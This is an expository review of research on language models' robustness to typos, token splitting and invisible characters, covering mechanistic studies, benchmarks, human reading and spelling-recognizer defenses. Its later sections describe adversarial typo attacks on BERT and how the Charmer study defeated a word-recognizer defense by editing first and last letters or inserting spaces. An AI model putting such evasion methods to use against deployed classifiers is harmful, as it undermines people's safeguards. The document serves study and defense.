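All the similarities are to the word from the successful run, here "poor". Swapping the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. This closed 53% of the gap (0.25/0.47), more than swapping any other single component did. Using the attention output from an unrelated word instead closed only 8%.

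The swap also raised the share of cases in which the model's most likely next token matched the one for the successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. The figure was 60.4% for the successful split itself, so attention in this one layer doesn't explain the whole recovery.

Pairs with the same first piece gave the opposite result. "Folder" and "food" both begin with "fo" in these splits, but the model recovers "folder" well and "food" badly. Here, swapping the attention output of layer 1 closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the feed-forward output closed 53%. This fits the two-step account, in which attention passes information about the earlier pieces to the last piece, and the feed-forward layer then combines the two.

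Longer words take a few more layers to recover. The hidden state at a word's last piece contained enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, but not until layer 6 for six-piece words. The pieces in between pass information from the first piece to the last.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all 12 models they tested, though the depth varied with how a model encodes token order. Two-piece words took 1 to 3 layers in models that use rotary encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens. They took 5 to 10 layers in GPT-2 and other models that learn a separate vector for each position.

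Llama2-7B needs only two layers here, while Kaplan and colleagues found the best recovery around layer 15, but the two experiments measure different stages of the process. Busigin and Pinter determined when the hidden state contains what the later layers need to complete the word, whereas Kaplan and colleagues determined when it looks most like the word's input embedding, which can happen much later.

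The two teams also disagree about what the feed-forward layers do. Kaplan and colleagues describe them as retrieving the word from an inner lexicon. To test this, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the feed-forward output of layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1 and then declined. They argue that a lookup would have shown a sudden step. However, a retrieved vector scaled by half still points toward the same word, so a lookup could also produce a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues also call their lexicon "soft" and allow several vectors to combine into one word, so this test can't easily distinguish the two accounts.

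Busigin and Pinter's experiments used only correctly spelled words, so the results explain how a model copes with fragmentation but not with wrong letters. If "loral" is split into "lo", "r" and "al", attention could pass information about the first two pieces to the last. That information would accurately describe the misspelling, but something else must still lead the model to "local" instead of "coral" or "floral", which also contain the "r".

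### Do models have neurons for typos?

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) searched for the neurons that recover the intended word. They gave models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word being defined ("cygnet"). For each of the three Gemma 2 models, they kept 5,000 definitions that the model answered correctly with high confidence, so accuracy on clean text was 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token of each definition, as measured by its gradient. With two typos, the example becomes "a youneg s5wan".

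A neuron that reacts to "youneg" might be reacting to the wrong letter or just to the split into "you, neg". The researchers therefore added a third version of each definition, with correct spelling but as many tokens as the version with the typo, such as "y, oung" for "young". They scored each neuron by its average activation:

typo score = activation with typos − the higher of its activations on clean text and on split text

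Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.2 on clean text, 0.9 on split text and 1.0 on text with typos. Its score is only 0.1, because it responds almost as strongly to the split alone. If its activation on split text were 0.3, the score would be 0.7. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% of neurons typo neurons and tested what happened when they turned them off:

| Gemma 2 model | Definitions | All neurons on | Random 0.5% off | Typo neurons off |
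|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2B | one typo | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 9B | clean | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 9B | one typo | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 27B | clean | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 27B | one typo | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

With all neurons on, the models usually gave the right answer despite a typo in an important word, and larger models did so more often. A single such typo reduced the number of correct answers by 14% for the smallest model and 5% for the largest. Each model was tested on questions it found easy, so the losses could be greater on harder ones.

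Turning off the typo neurons hurt performance on clean text about as much as on text with typos. Compared with turning off random neurons, it lowered the 2B model's score by 14 points on both kinds of text, the 9B model's by 6 points on both, and the 27B model's by 2 points on clean text and 3 on text with typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also help process grammar and word structure in general.

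Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, since the researchers ran each experiment only once. Turning off random neurons should not have helped, but it raised the 9B model's accuracy on definitions with typos from 0.93 to 0.96. The researchers also point out that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs.

Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that the model still got right with 100 that it got wrong, which gives a hint of where the repair takes place. In all three Gemma 2 models, the successful cases had more typo neurons between about 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. In the 9B and 27B models, the failures had more of them in the earliest layers. The researchers think the middle layers use the wider context to work out the intended word, while the earliest and last layers deal with neighboring pieces.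 This is plausible, but they inferred these roles partly from other research on what different layers do.

The same search among attention heads was less informative. In the 27B model, turning off random heads reduced accuracy on clean definitions to 0.35, while turning off the supposed typo heads reduced it only to 0.69.

### Broken-up words and added noise

To separate the harm of splitting words from the harm of added characters, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, gave models grade-school math problems from a test called GSM8K. In one condition they left the text unchanged but made every character a separate token. In another they inserted an invisible character after every visible one, including spaces. They used variation selectors, Unicode characters that normally choose between different forms of a symbol,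 so a person sees no change in the text. These were the scores, with extended reasoning switched off for the Qwen models in the noise condition:

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | One invisible character after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 10.0% |

These models lost between 2.6 and 5.3 points when they read the text letter by letter, compared with between 42 and 84 from the added characters. Splitting each word at one random position lowered scores even less than splitting it into letters. Qwen3-30B still scored 93.5% and Llama3.1-70B 93.2%.

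These small losses are compatible with the failure of "advance, d". Busigin and Pinter mostly tested words on their own and, for their swaps, selected pairs with a large difference between success and failure. In a math problem, the surrounding words can make up for a badly recovered one, and the model can still get the right number if it misses a word that the calculation doesn't depend on.

Inserting a greater variety of invisible characters lowered accuracy more, probably because the models had more trouble recognizing them as noise. Zhuo and colleagues also tested a visible character, the letter "A". Surprisingly, Qwen3-30B was less accurate with one "A" after every character (3.2%) than with two.

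The tokenizer explains this anomaly. With one "A" after each letter, "local" becomes "lAoAcAaAlA", and the tokenizer can merge an "A" with a neighboring letter into one token, such as "lA". The original letter then no longer has its own token. With two, the tokenizer may be more likely to make "AA" its own token and keep the original letters separate, but this is a guess. When the researchers forced the tokenizer to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared. Single letters are therefore easier for the model to use than larger pieces that mix letters with noise.

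### Typos and shuffled letters

The invisible characters leave all the original letters in place and in order, which typos don't. In a later version of the paper, from February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues added two kinds of damage to the letters themselves. One applies four edits in a row to each selected word: a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion. The other shuffles all the letters of the word, so that a problem begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi" ("A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber"). They altered only words of three or more letters and left the numbers intact. Qwen3-30B scored as follows without extended reasoning:

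| Share of words altered | Four edits per word | Shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 40.7% |

The model solved 40.7% of the problems when every word of three or more letters was shuffled, but almost none when each of those words had four edits instead. Shuffling keeps all the letters of a word, so the model can treat it as an anagram. The four edits remove or replace letters and add wrong ones, which leaves less information about the intended word, even though most letters stay closer to their original positions. Four edits per word is far more than people usually make by accident. Each kind of edit on its own reduced accuracy by no more than 40%, with deletions doing the most harm and insertions the least.

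When Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text before each problem, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with 30% misspelled words rose from 48.2% to between 58% and 61%, but its accuracy with an invisible character after every character fell from 43.4% to as low as 5.2%. The researchers take the fall as evidence that the model doesn't apply a fixed rule such as "skip every second character", which would work equally well in a long text. The background text also helped with 30% to 70% shuffled words, but at 100% the reported accuracy fell from 40.7% to about 1%, which the researchers don't explain.

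### Recovery in the written answer

A model can also recover the intended text in its output, by writing a clean version before it solves the problem. This probably helps explain why models that write out extended reasoning handle noise better. With one invisible character inserted after every character, Qwen3-30B scored 57.5% with extended reasoning and 43.4% without. With three inserted after every character, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 70.6%, while DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without extended reasoning, scored 32.8%.

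Llama3.1-70B hardly ever wrote out a clean version by itself. When Zhuo and colleagues told it to remove the meaningless characters first, its accuracy with one invisible character after each visible one rose from 10.0% to 16.2%. With a worked example in the prompt as well, it reached 50.8%. A language model then sorted the responses by whether the rewritten problem kept the original meaning:

| Rewritten problem | Share of responses | Correct answers among them |
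|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.9% | 80% |
| Wrong or incomplete | 49.1% | 22% |

The model was almost four times as likely to solve a problem when it had rewritten the text correctly, but it still got a fifth of those problems wrong. It also solved more than a fifth of the problems it had rewritten badly, perhaps because the errors often left the numbers and key relationships intact.

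## When the noise is harmless for a task

A model can answer correctly without recovering every word, as the badly rewritten math problems show. Whether a misspelling does harm depends on whether the altered text still contains the information the task needs and whether the model still uses it. When a model fails on misspelled text, a better model could help only if that information is still there.

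### What people can still read

Researchers usually check whether the information is still there by asking people. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 news stories that their classifier had sorted correctly and altered half of them with HotFlip, so that the classifier got every altered story wrong. At least three crowd workers sorted each story by topic. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the altered stories still contained nearly everything a person needs to recognize the topic.

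A topic is easy to preserve, though, because a reader who can't make out one word of a news story still has dozens of others. Experiments on reading itself are a harder test. In *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, Rawlinson (1976) had adults and children read text with some letters shuffled or replaced. He concluded that readers identify the middle letters of a word largely regardless of their position, while beginnings and endings matter more. In 2003 a jumbled text on the internet turned this into the claim that only the first and last letters have to be in the right place.

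Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured what the jumbling costs. Thirty students read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers had swapped letters in about 40% of the words:

| Position of the swap | "could", "solve", "problem" become | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | could, solve, problem | 255 | – |
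| Inside the word | cuold, slove, probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | coudl, sloev, problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | oculd, oslve, rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, but half of them reported a few words they hadn't understood. Replacing letters impairs reading far more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing the middle letters of words with dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled reading time and replacing the first letters ("fyoblem") quadrupled it. Comprehension also fell. In the previous section, Qwen3-30B similarly handled shuffled letters much better than missing or added ones.

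"People can still read it" can mean anything from a barely noticeable delay to a real loss of understanding. HotFlip mostly replaces letters, which is the harder kind of edit for readers. But it altered only about 4% of the characters, and the crowd workers only had to name a topic.

### When the altered text no longer contains the answer

The website of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives an example of a scrambled sentence that no reader can solve: "The sprehas had ponits and patles." The original might be "The sherpas had pitons and plates", "The shapers had points and pleats" or "The seraphs had pintos and petals". All three keep the first and last letters of each word in place. A reader can still tell that they owned something, because that is true under every reading, but can't tell what they owned.

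This gives a general rule. An altered text still contains the necessary information if every original that could plausibly lie behind it has the same correct answer. Some texts fail this test after a single edit:

- An edit can produce another real word that fits the sentence. "The company hired her" and "The company fired her" differ by one letter.
- Names have close neighbors in spelling that the context often can't rule out, such as "Iran" and "Iraq".
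- In an order number, nearly any string of digits is as plausible as any other, unless the number includes a check digit that exposes errors.
- In a question about spelling, the letters are the subject. "How many times does r occur in strawbery?" has the answer 2 for the string as written and 3 for the intended word. Language models have had trouble counting letters even in correctly spelled words, as Jain and colleagues point out.

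Arithmetic shows most clearly that the loss depends on the task. Suppose a reader can't tell whether a digit n is 2 or 6, and the task is to give n mod m, the remainder after dividing n by m:

| Task | Answer for 2 | Answer for 6 | Confusing them is |
|---|---|---|---|
| n mod 2 | 0 | 0 | harmless |
| n mod 3 | 2 | 0 | harmful |
| n mod 4 | 2 | 2 | harmless |

The two numbers differ by 4, so the confusion is harmless exactly when m divides 4. If the unclear digit is in the tens place, as in 21 and 61, the numbers differ by 40, and the confusion is also harmless for m = 5, 8 or 10. It is never harmless for m = 3, because 4, 40 and 400 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

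The same holds for vectors. A model that gave 2 and 6 the same vector could still sort numbers perfectly into odd and even, but it would get the remainder after division by 3 wrong for at least one of them.

Several of the studies below try to keep the necessary information in the text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, did not alter numbers, whether written as digits or as words like "three". Jain and colleagues changed only letters, and in programming tasks they changed only those in the written description, not the code. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had a language model check samples of the altered questions and three experts check a smaller number. All crucial information remained in 99.8% of the judged cases. Wrong answers in these tests are therefore mostly the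 model's failures.

### A classifier that averages ten words

A very simple classifier shows when a model still uses the information. Suppose it reads a ten-word review, averages the ten word vectors, and computes a score from the average with a weight vector w of length 1:

score = w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀) / 10

A positive score means a favorable review and a negative one an unfavorable review, so the margin is simply the distance of the score from 0. Let the score be 0.30. A typo now moves one word's vector by d. The score changes by

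w · d / 10 = (length of d) × (cosine between d and w) / 10

This cosine compares the move with the classifier's weights. It isn't the cosine similarity between the misspelling and the intended word. If the move lowers the score, the results are:

| Length of the move | Cosine with the weights (size) | Change in score | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.26 | unchanged |
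| 4 | 0.9 | −0.36 | −0.06 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.21 | unchanged |

The first two moves are equally long, but only one changes the answer. The third is a quarter as long as the first and does more than twice the damage. Distance only limits how much effect a move can have. A move shorter than 10 × 0.30 = 3 can't change the answer, whatever its direction, and a move of length 4 changes it only if its cosine with the weights exceeds 0.75.

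In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. For vectors of 300 numbers, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/√300, or 0.06, so a random move of length 4 would change the score by only about 0.02. The neighbor lists show that misspellings don't move vectors in random directions, but this geometry helps explain how a misspelling can move a vector far without affecting the answer.

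Most models don't count all words equally. If a word has weight a instead of 1/10, the answer stays the same as long as

a × (length of the move) × (cosine with the weights) < margin

A typo is harmless if the word has little weight, if the vector moves in a direction the task doesn't use, or if the margin is wide. Redundant context also makes a typo less likely to change the answer. For example, two reviews can both score 0.30 with different wording. In the first, "superb", "funny" and "moving" contribute 0.15 each, and the other words contribute −0.15 in total. In the second, "masterpiece" contributes 0.45, and the other words again contribute −0.15. If a typo removes the contribution of "superb", the first review still scores 0.15. If a typo removes the contribution of "masterpiece", the second review falls to −0.15 and gets the wrong label.

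Large language models are not linear, so the inequality is only an approximation for them. Their later layers may recover the word and shrink the move. They also compute the weight of each token from the text, so a typo can change how much the other words count.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested this last effect on math problems with typos in 10% of the words. They replaced the input vectors of the misspelled words with the clean ones, replaced the attention pattern with that of the clean text, or did both. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each repair recovered, with negative numbers where accuracy fell further:

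| Model | Points lost to typos | Clean vectors | Clean attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 56% | −41% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 25% | −25% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −27% | −59% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 21% | −164% | −50% |

Restoring the original vectors clearly helped only Llama. Each test had 100 problems, so the uncertainty is large, especially for Qwen, which had lost very little accuracy. But three of the four models recovered about half or more of their lost accuracy with both repairs, so a shifted vector is only part of what goes wrong.

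### Which tasks suffer most

The same researchers compared four tasks, again altering one character in 10% of the words. BoolQ asks a yes-or-no question about a passage, PIQA asks which of two ways of doing something makes physical sense, HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a text, and GSM8K is the math test from the previous section. These are averages over the four models:

| Task | Guessing | Clean | Neighboring keys | Swapped letters |
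|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 50% | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% |

Adding fillers such as "um" hardly changed the scores, so longer prompts alone don't explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step math is the most vulnerable task. That holds for swaps, but wrong-key typos lowered scores by more points on PIQA and HellaSwag than on math.

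The comparison also has to allow for guessing. A model that understood nothing would still get about half of the PIQA questions right, so it has less to lose than on GSM8K. A fairer measure is

share lost = (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos) / (clean accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

By this measure, the models lost 55% of their ability on PIQA with wrong keys, 37% on HellaSwag, 26% on BoolQ and 19% on GSM8K. With swaps, the loss rose to 35% on GSM8K and fell to 20% on BoolQ.

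BoolQ's low losses fit the condition about redundant context, because its passages often contain several clues to the answer. PIQA offers little redundancy, since its questions are short and its two options may differ in only a few words. Math problems also offer little. If a solution depends on eight details and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets all eight right only 78% of the time (0.97⁸).

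Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of a model's attention goes to the misspelled words. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share was lower on GSM8K than on BoolQ, yet swaps reduced scores by 28 points on GSM8K and 8 on BoolQ. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the model can find the displaced evidence elsewhere in the prompt, and they found that numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K. If some swaps reversed digits, turning 48 into 84, the original numbers were lost and no model could have solved those problems as intended.

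The size of the effect on math is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues report losses of 18, 5 and 38 points in three experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, each with wrong-key typos in 10% of the words. The 38-point loss comes from only 100 problems, but that alone can't account for such a wide range.

Zhao and colleagues tried to imitate human typing. Their program mostly picks neighboring keys or common slips, favors long words, and never changes a word's first letter. People judged 10 of 15 English sentences altered this way to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random typos. In one experiment the researchers ran a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in English, German, French and Hindi. The last two columns apply the same correction for guessing to the fall between a typo rate of 10% and one of 70%:

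| Task | 10% typos | 70% typos | Share lost | Share lost, random typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 55.8 | 43.2 | 56% | 68% |
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 43.4 | 31.3 | 66% | 48% |
| Belebele (questions about a passage) | 76.6 | 61.9 | 29% | 37% |
| MGSM (grade-school math) | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% | 74% |

Across all their models, Zhao and colleagues describe XNLI as comparatively robust and math as highly susceptible. For this model, XNLI looks robust partly because its score without typos was already closer to the one in three expected from guessing. Random typos hurt math more than any other task, but realistic typos hurt it least. The researchers think models may have learned to read common human typos from their training text. The task with a passage did fairly well, as BoolQ did, which is the most consistent pattern across the two studies.

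A model with low scores can also look robust, because if it is mostly guessing, typos can't lower its accuracy much. In *LANTERN* (2026), some small models did slightly better with typos than without, and GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, showed no clear pattern.

Evidence on programming is thinner. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B many misspelled versions of each problem and counted how often at least one of k attempts succeeded. On programming and math, the misspelled prompts did worse than the same number of attempts on the clean prompt. The comparison isn't exact, because the clean attempts varied through random sampling and the misspelled ones only through their typos. Misspelled prompts usually did better than correctly spelled ones split into unusual tokens, possibly because each typo affected a single letter, while resplitting could break a token into many pieces.

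Short texts have the least redundancy. In the averaging classifier, a word in a five-word text has twice the weight of a word in a ten-word text. Web searches are short and contain many typos, but the nearest evidence here concerns short user requests. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on recognizing what a user wants. Among the 28 with reasonable accuracy on clean requests, typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for one model and by 6.9 to 26 points for the others. Writing everything in lowercase did no measurable harm, and swapping neighboring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average. The test used only one generated set of typos for 500 requests, so the ranking of individual models may change with another set.

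In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk altered every word of a sentence and found character-based translation systems overly sensitive to typos (*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, cited by Ebrahimi and colleagues). Gemma 3's translation score fell by 16% when the rate of realistic typos rose from 10% to 70%, and by 32% when the typos were random. Translation scores give partial credit, so one misread word lowers them only slightly, while one misread number can make a math answer entirely wrong.

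### Languages and model sizes

Zhao and colleagues also compared languages. The table gives the relative change in score when 10% of the words contain a realistic typo, averaged over the tasks available in each language:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
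| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

Gemma's scores in English went up slightly, so typos at this rate did it no measurable harm on average. The researchers conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training text and the Latin script. The averages support this, but the results for individual models don't always; Qwen lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. The Greek average may look better than it should because it includes no math or exam questions.

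Models coped better with typos when they translated from English than into English. The typos were in the source sentence, so English typos did less harm than typos in the other languages.

The kind of edit also matters within a language. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, changing letters inside Korean syllable blocks lowered accuracy more than deleting spaces did, even for two large models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Deleting spaces preserves more information because it leaves every letter in place.

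Larger models usually lose less of their score to typos. With 10% typos in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. But the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the one in between lost 8.2%. Additional training to follow instructions raised the scores but didn't reduce the damage from typos. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't reduce it either.

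### Results for commercial models

For the largest commercial models, the effect of noise ranges from minor to serious. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They also tried splitting words, merging them and adding spaces. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful of these edits, typos included, lowered scores by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. The average drop from typos alone was therefore no larger than these figures.

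Zhu and colleagues report larger losses on their four tasks, with typos in 10% of the words:

| Model | Clean | Neighboring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |

Typos hurt GPT-5.4 more with extended reasoning than without it. With invisible characters, by contrast, extended reasoning helped. A model can restore the original text exactly by removing invisible characters, but it has to guess the intended word when it sees a typo. A long chain of reasoning may build on a wrong guess, though this explanation is speculative. These tests include no frontier model newer than GPT-5.4.

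### Harmless on average or against every edit

All these scores are averages over randomly placed typos, so they don't measure robust accuracy. Chosen typos can do much more harm, as the averaging classifier shows. Suppose all ten words contain a typo, and each typo changes the score by 0.04. If the changes go up or down at random, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.04 × √10 = 0.13, well within the margin of 0.30. An attacker who picks typos that all lower the score needs only eight to exceed that margin, because 8 × 0.04 = 0.32.

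The choice of measure makes a similar difference. Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 misspelled versions of a question correctly, and someone draws three of the ten at random:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% |
| Chance that at least one of the three answers is right | 100% |
| Chance that all three are right | 47% |
| Right on all ten versions? | No |

Jain and colleagues' measure counts a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. This suits programming, where a user can run every attempt and keep the one that passes the tests. Under robust accuracy, this question would count as a failure.

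Even two models with the same average accuracy can differ completely in this respect. Romanou and colleagues measure the difference by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the same question getting right and wrong answers in different versions:

brittleness = variation between versions of the same question / total variation

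Suppose one model answers three-quarters of the questions correctly in every version and fails on the rest in every version. Another model answers each question correctly in three-quarters of that question's versions. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but the first has a brittleness of 0 and the second a brittleness of 1. On the versions tested, the first has a robust accuracy of 75% and the second has a robust accuracy of 0%.

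Romanou and colleagues found that changes in form accounted for up to half of the total variation for some real models. That figure covers all their edits, including paraphrases and added punctuation, and may include some randomness in the models' answers. Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. If typos turn 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, its accuracy falls by only two percentage points, although the result changes for 8% of the questions.

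## Correcting misspellings and training models to tolerate them

The most direct defense is to correct the spelling before the model reads the text. "Loral" is one edit from at least six words, so a corrector needs the rest of the sentence to choose among them. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a small network that reads a whole sentence and predicts every intended word. The classifier then receives these predictions instead of the original text. The same network can protect several classifiers, and it can be trained on any text, because a program can misspell the words and use the originals as the correct answers.

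### A word recognizer in front of the classifier

The design follows Rawlinson's finding that readers rely less on the order of a word's middle letters than on its beginning and end. The recognizer represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between:

| String | First | Last | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| local | l | l | a, c, o |
| lcoal | l | l | a, c, o |
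| loral | l | l | a, o, r |
| loyal | l | l | a, o, y |
| coral | c | l | a, o, r |

The network receives the same input for "lcoal" and "local", so swapping inner letters has no effect on it. "Loral" differs by one letter from "local", "loyal" and "coral". The network can learn to rule out "coral" because the misspellings in its training data change only inner letters, so the first letter is always right. It has to use context to choose between "local" and "loyal", and to distinguish correctly spelled words such as "trail" and "trial", which also produce identical inputs.

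For each input word, the network either picks one of 10,000 words from the film reviews it was trained on or marks the word as unknown. Unknown words are common and attackers can exploit them, so Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to handle them. Pass-through gives the classifier the original string, misspelled or not. The neutral fallback replaces the word with "a", which is about equally common in favorable and unfavorable reviews. The background fallback uses a second recognizer with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews.

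The researchers tested the recognizer on reviews with an edit in every word of four or more letters, except very common words such as "with". With the background fallback, it got 6.9% of the words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through, 10.6% for the neutral fallback and 11.2% for the spelling corrector After the Deadline. The large recognizer on its own got 8.7% wrong, so the combination worked better than either part.

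They then attacked a version of BERT that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. The attack could insert, delete or swap letters inside a word, or replace one with a letter from a neighboring key, and it tried every possible edit until the model's classification changed. To make two edits, it kept the edit that lowered the model's confidence most, then searched for a second.

| Defense | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
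|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random edits | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, background | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

A single edit lowered BERT's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. With the neutral fallback, its accuracy under the same attack was 75%. The attacker tried every allowed edit, so the one-edit figures are true robust accuracies under these rules. The two-edit figures are only upper bounds. The edits rarely changed the meaning. In a check of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 still expressed the original opinion.

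The results for swaps confirm how the recognizer works. With the neutral fallback, BERT scored 88.3% whether there were no swaps, one or two. With pass-through, one swap lowered its score from 89.8% to 85.5%, because unknown words reached the classifier with their letters still swapped.

### How many different inputs an attacker can produce

The background fallback made the fewest mistakes in recognizing words, but the neutral fallback protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, which they average over many sentences:

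sensitivity = number of different inputs that reach the classifier / number of edits tried

Suppose an attacker tries 20 edits of "beautiful". The recognizer returns "beautiful" for 14 of them, "bountiful" for two and "unknown" for four. With the neutral fallback, the classifier can receive only three different inputs ("beautiful", "bountiful" or "a"), so the sensitivity is 3/20, or 15%. With pass-through, BERT receives the four unknown strings unchanged, which makes six different inputs and a sensitivity of 30%. A whole-word classifier would turn those four strings into the same unknown token, so its sensitivity would be 15%.

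The measured values follow this pattern. With all four kinds of edit mixed and a classifier that reads characters or word pieces, sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background fallback and 11.3% with the neutral one. With a whole-word classifier, pass-through also gave 11.3%. Sensitivity can't be compared between kinds of edit, though. All inner swaps of a word look the same to the recognizer, so with the neutral fallback they all give the classifier the same input, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the number of possible swaps. A short word with few possible swaps therefore gets a high value, even though the attacker can produce only one input.

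The number of available inputs also helps explain which classifiers were easiest to fool without a defense:

| What the classifier reads | No attack | One edit | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 30% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 54% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 49% |

The letters that survive a random edit help a character-based classifier, as the *CharacterBERT* experiment showed. But each misspelling is a new input for such a classifier, which gives an attacker who tries every edit more chances to succeed. The first three classifiers in the table have the same basic design, so they make a fairly clean comparison. BERT differs in other ways too, so its result is weaker evidence about word pieces.

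The researchers also tested BERT on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 200 pairs. Without any attack, the neutral fallback lowered accuracy from 89% to 84% because it replaced correctly spelled names. If neither "Novak" nor "Petrov" is in the vocabulary, "Novak resigned" and "Petrov resigned" both become "a resigned". Pass-through left accuracy at 89% and was nearly as accurate as the neutral fallback under attack. After two edits, accuracy was 81.5% with pass-through, 82.5% with the neutral fallback and 31% for BERT alone.

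### Charmer's retest of the recognizer

Pruthi and colleagues restricted their attacker so that every word would stay readable. In their 2024 paper on Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the same kind of recognizer, put it in front of BERT and allowed up to ten edits per review. They then lifted the restrictions one at a time:

| Restriction lifted | Success of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 70.3% |
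| At most one edit per word | 74.1% |
| No edits to words under four letters | 74.6% |
| No edits to a word's last letter | 93.9% |
| No edits to a word's first letter | 98.6% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2% |
| All five | 100% |

The recognizer fails when the attacker can change a word's first or last letter because it learned to rely on both during training. A person can easily read "kocal" as "local", but the training data had no first-letter errors of this kind. Allowing other characters probably helps the attacker because it can then insert a space. The recognizer returns one word for every string between spaces, so it can't rejoin "lo cal".

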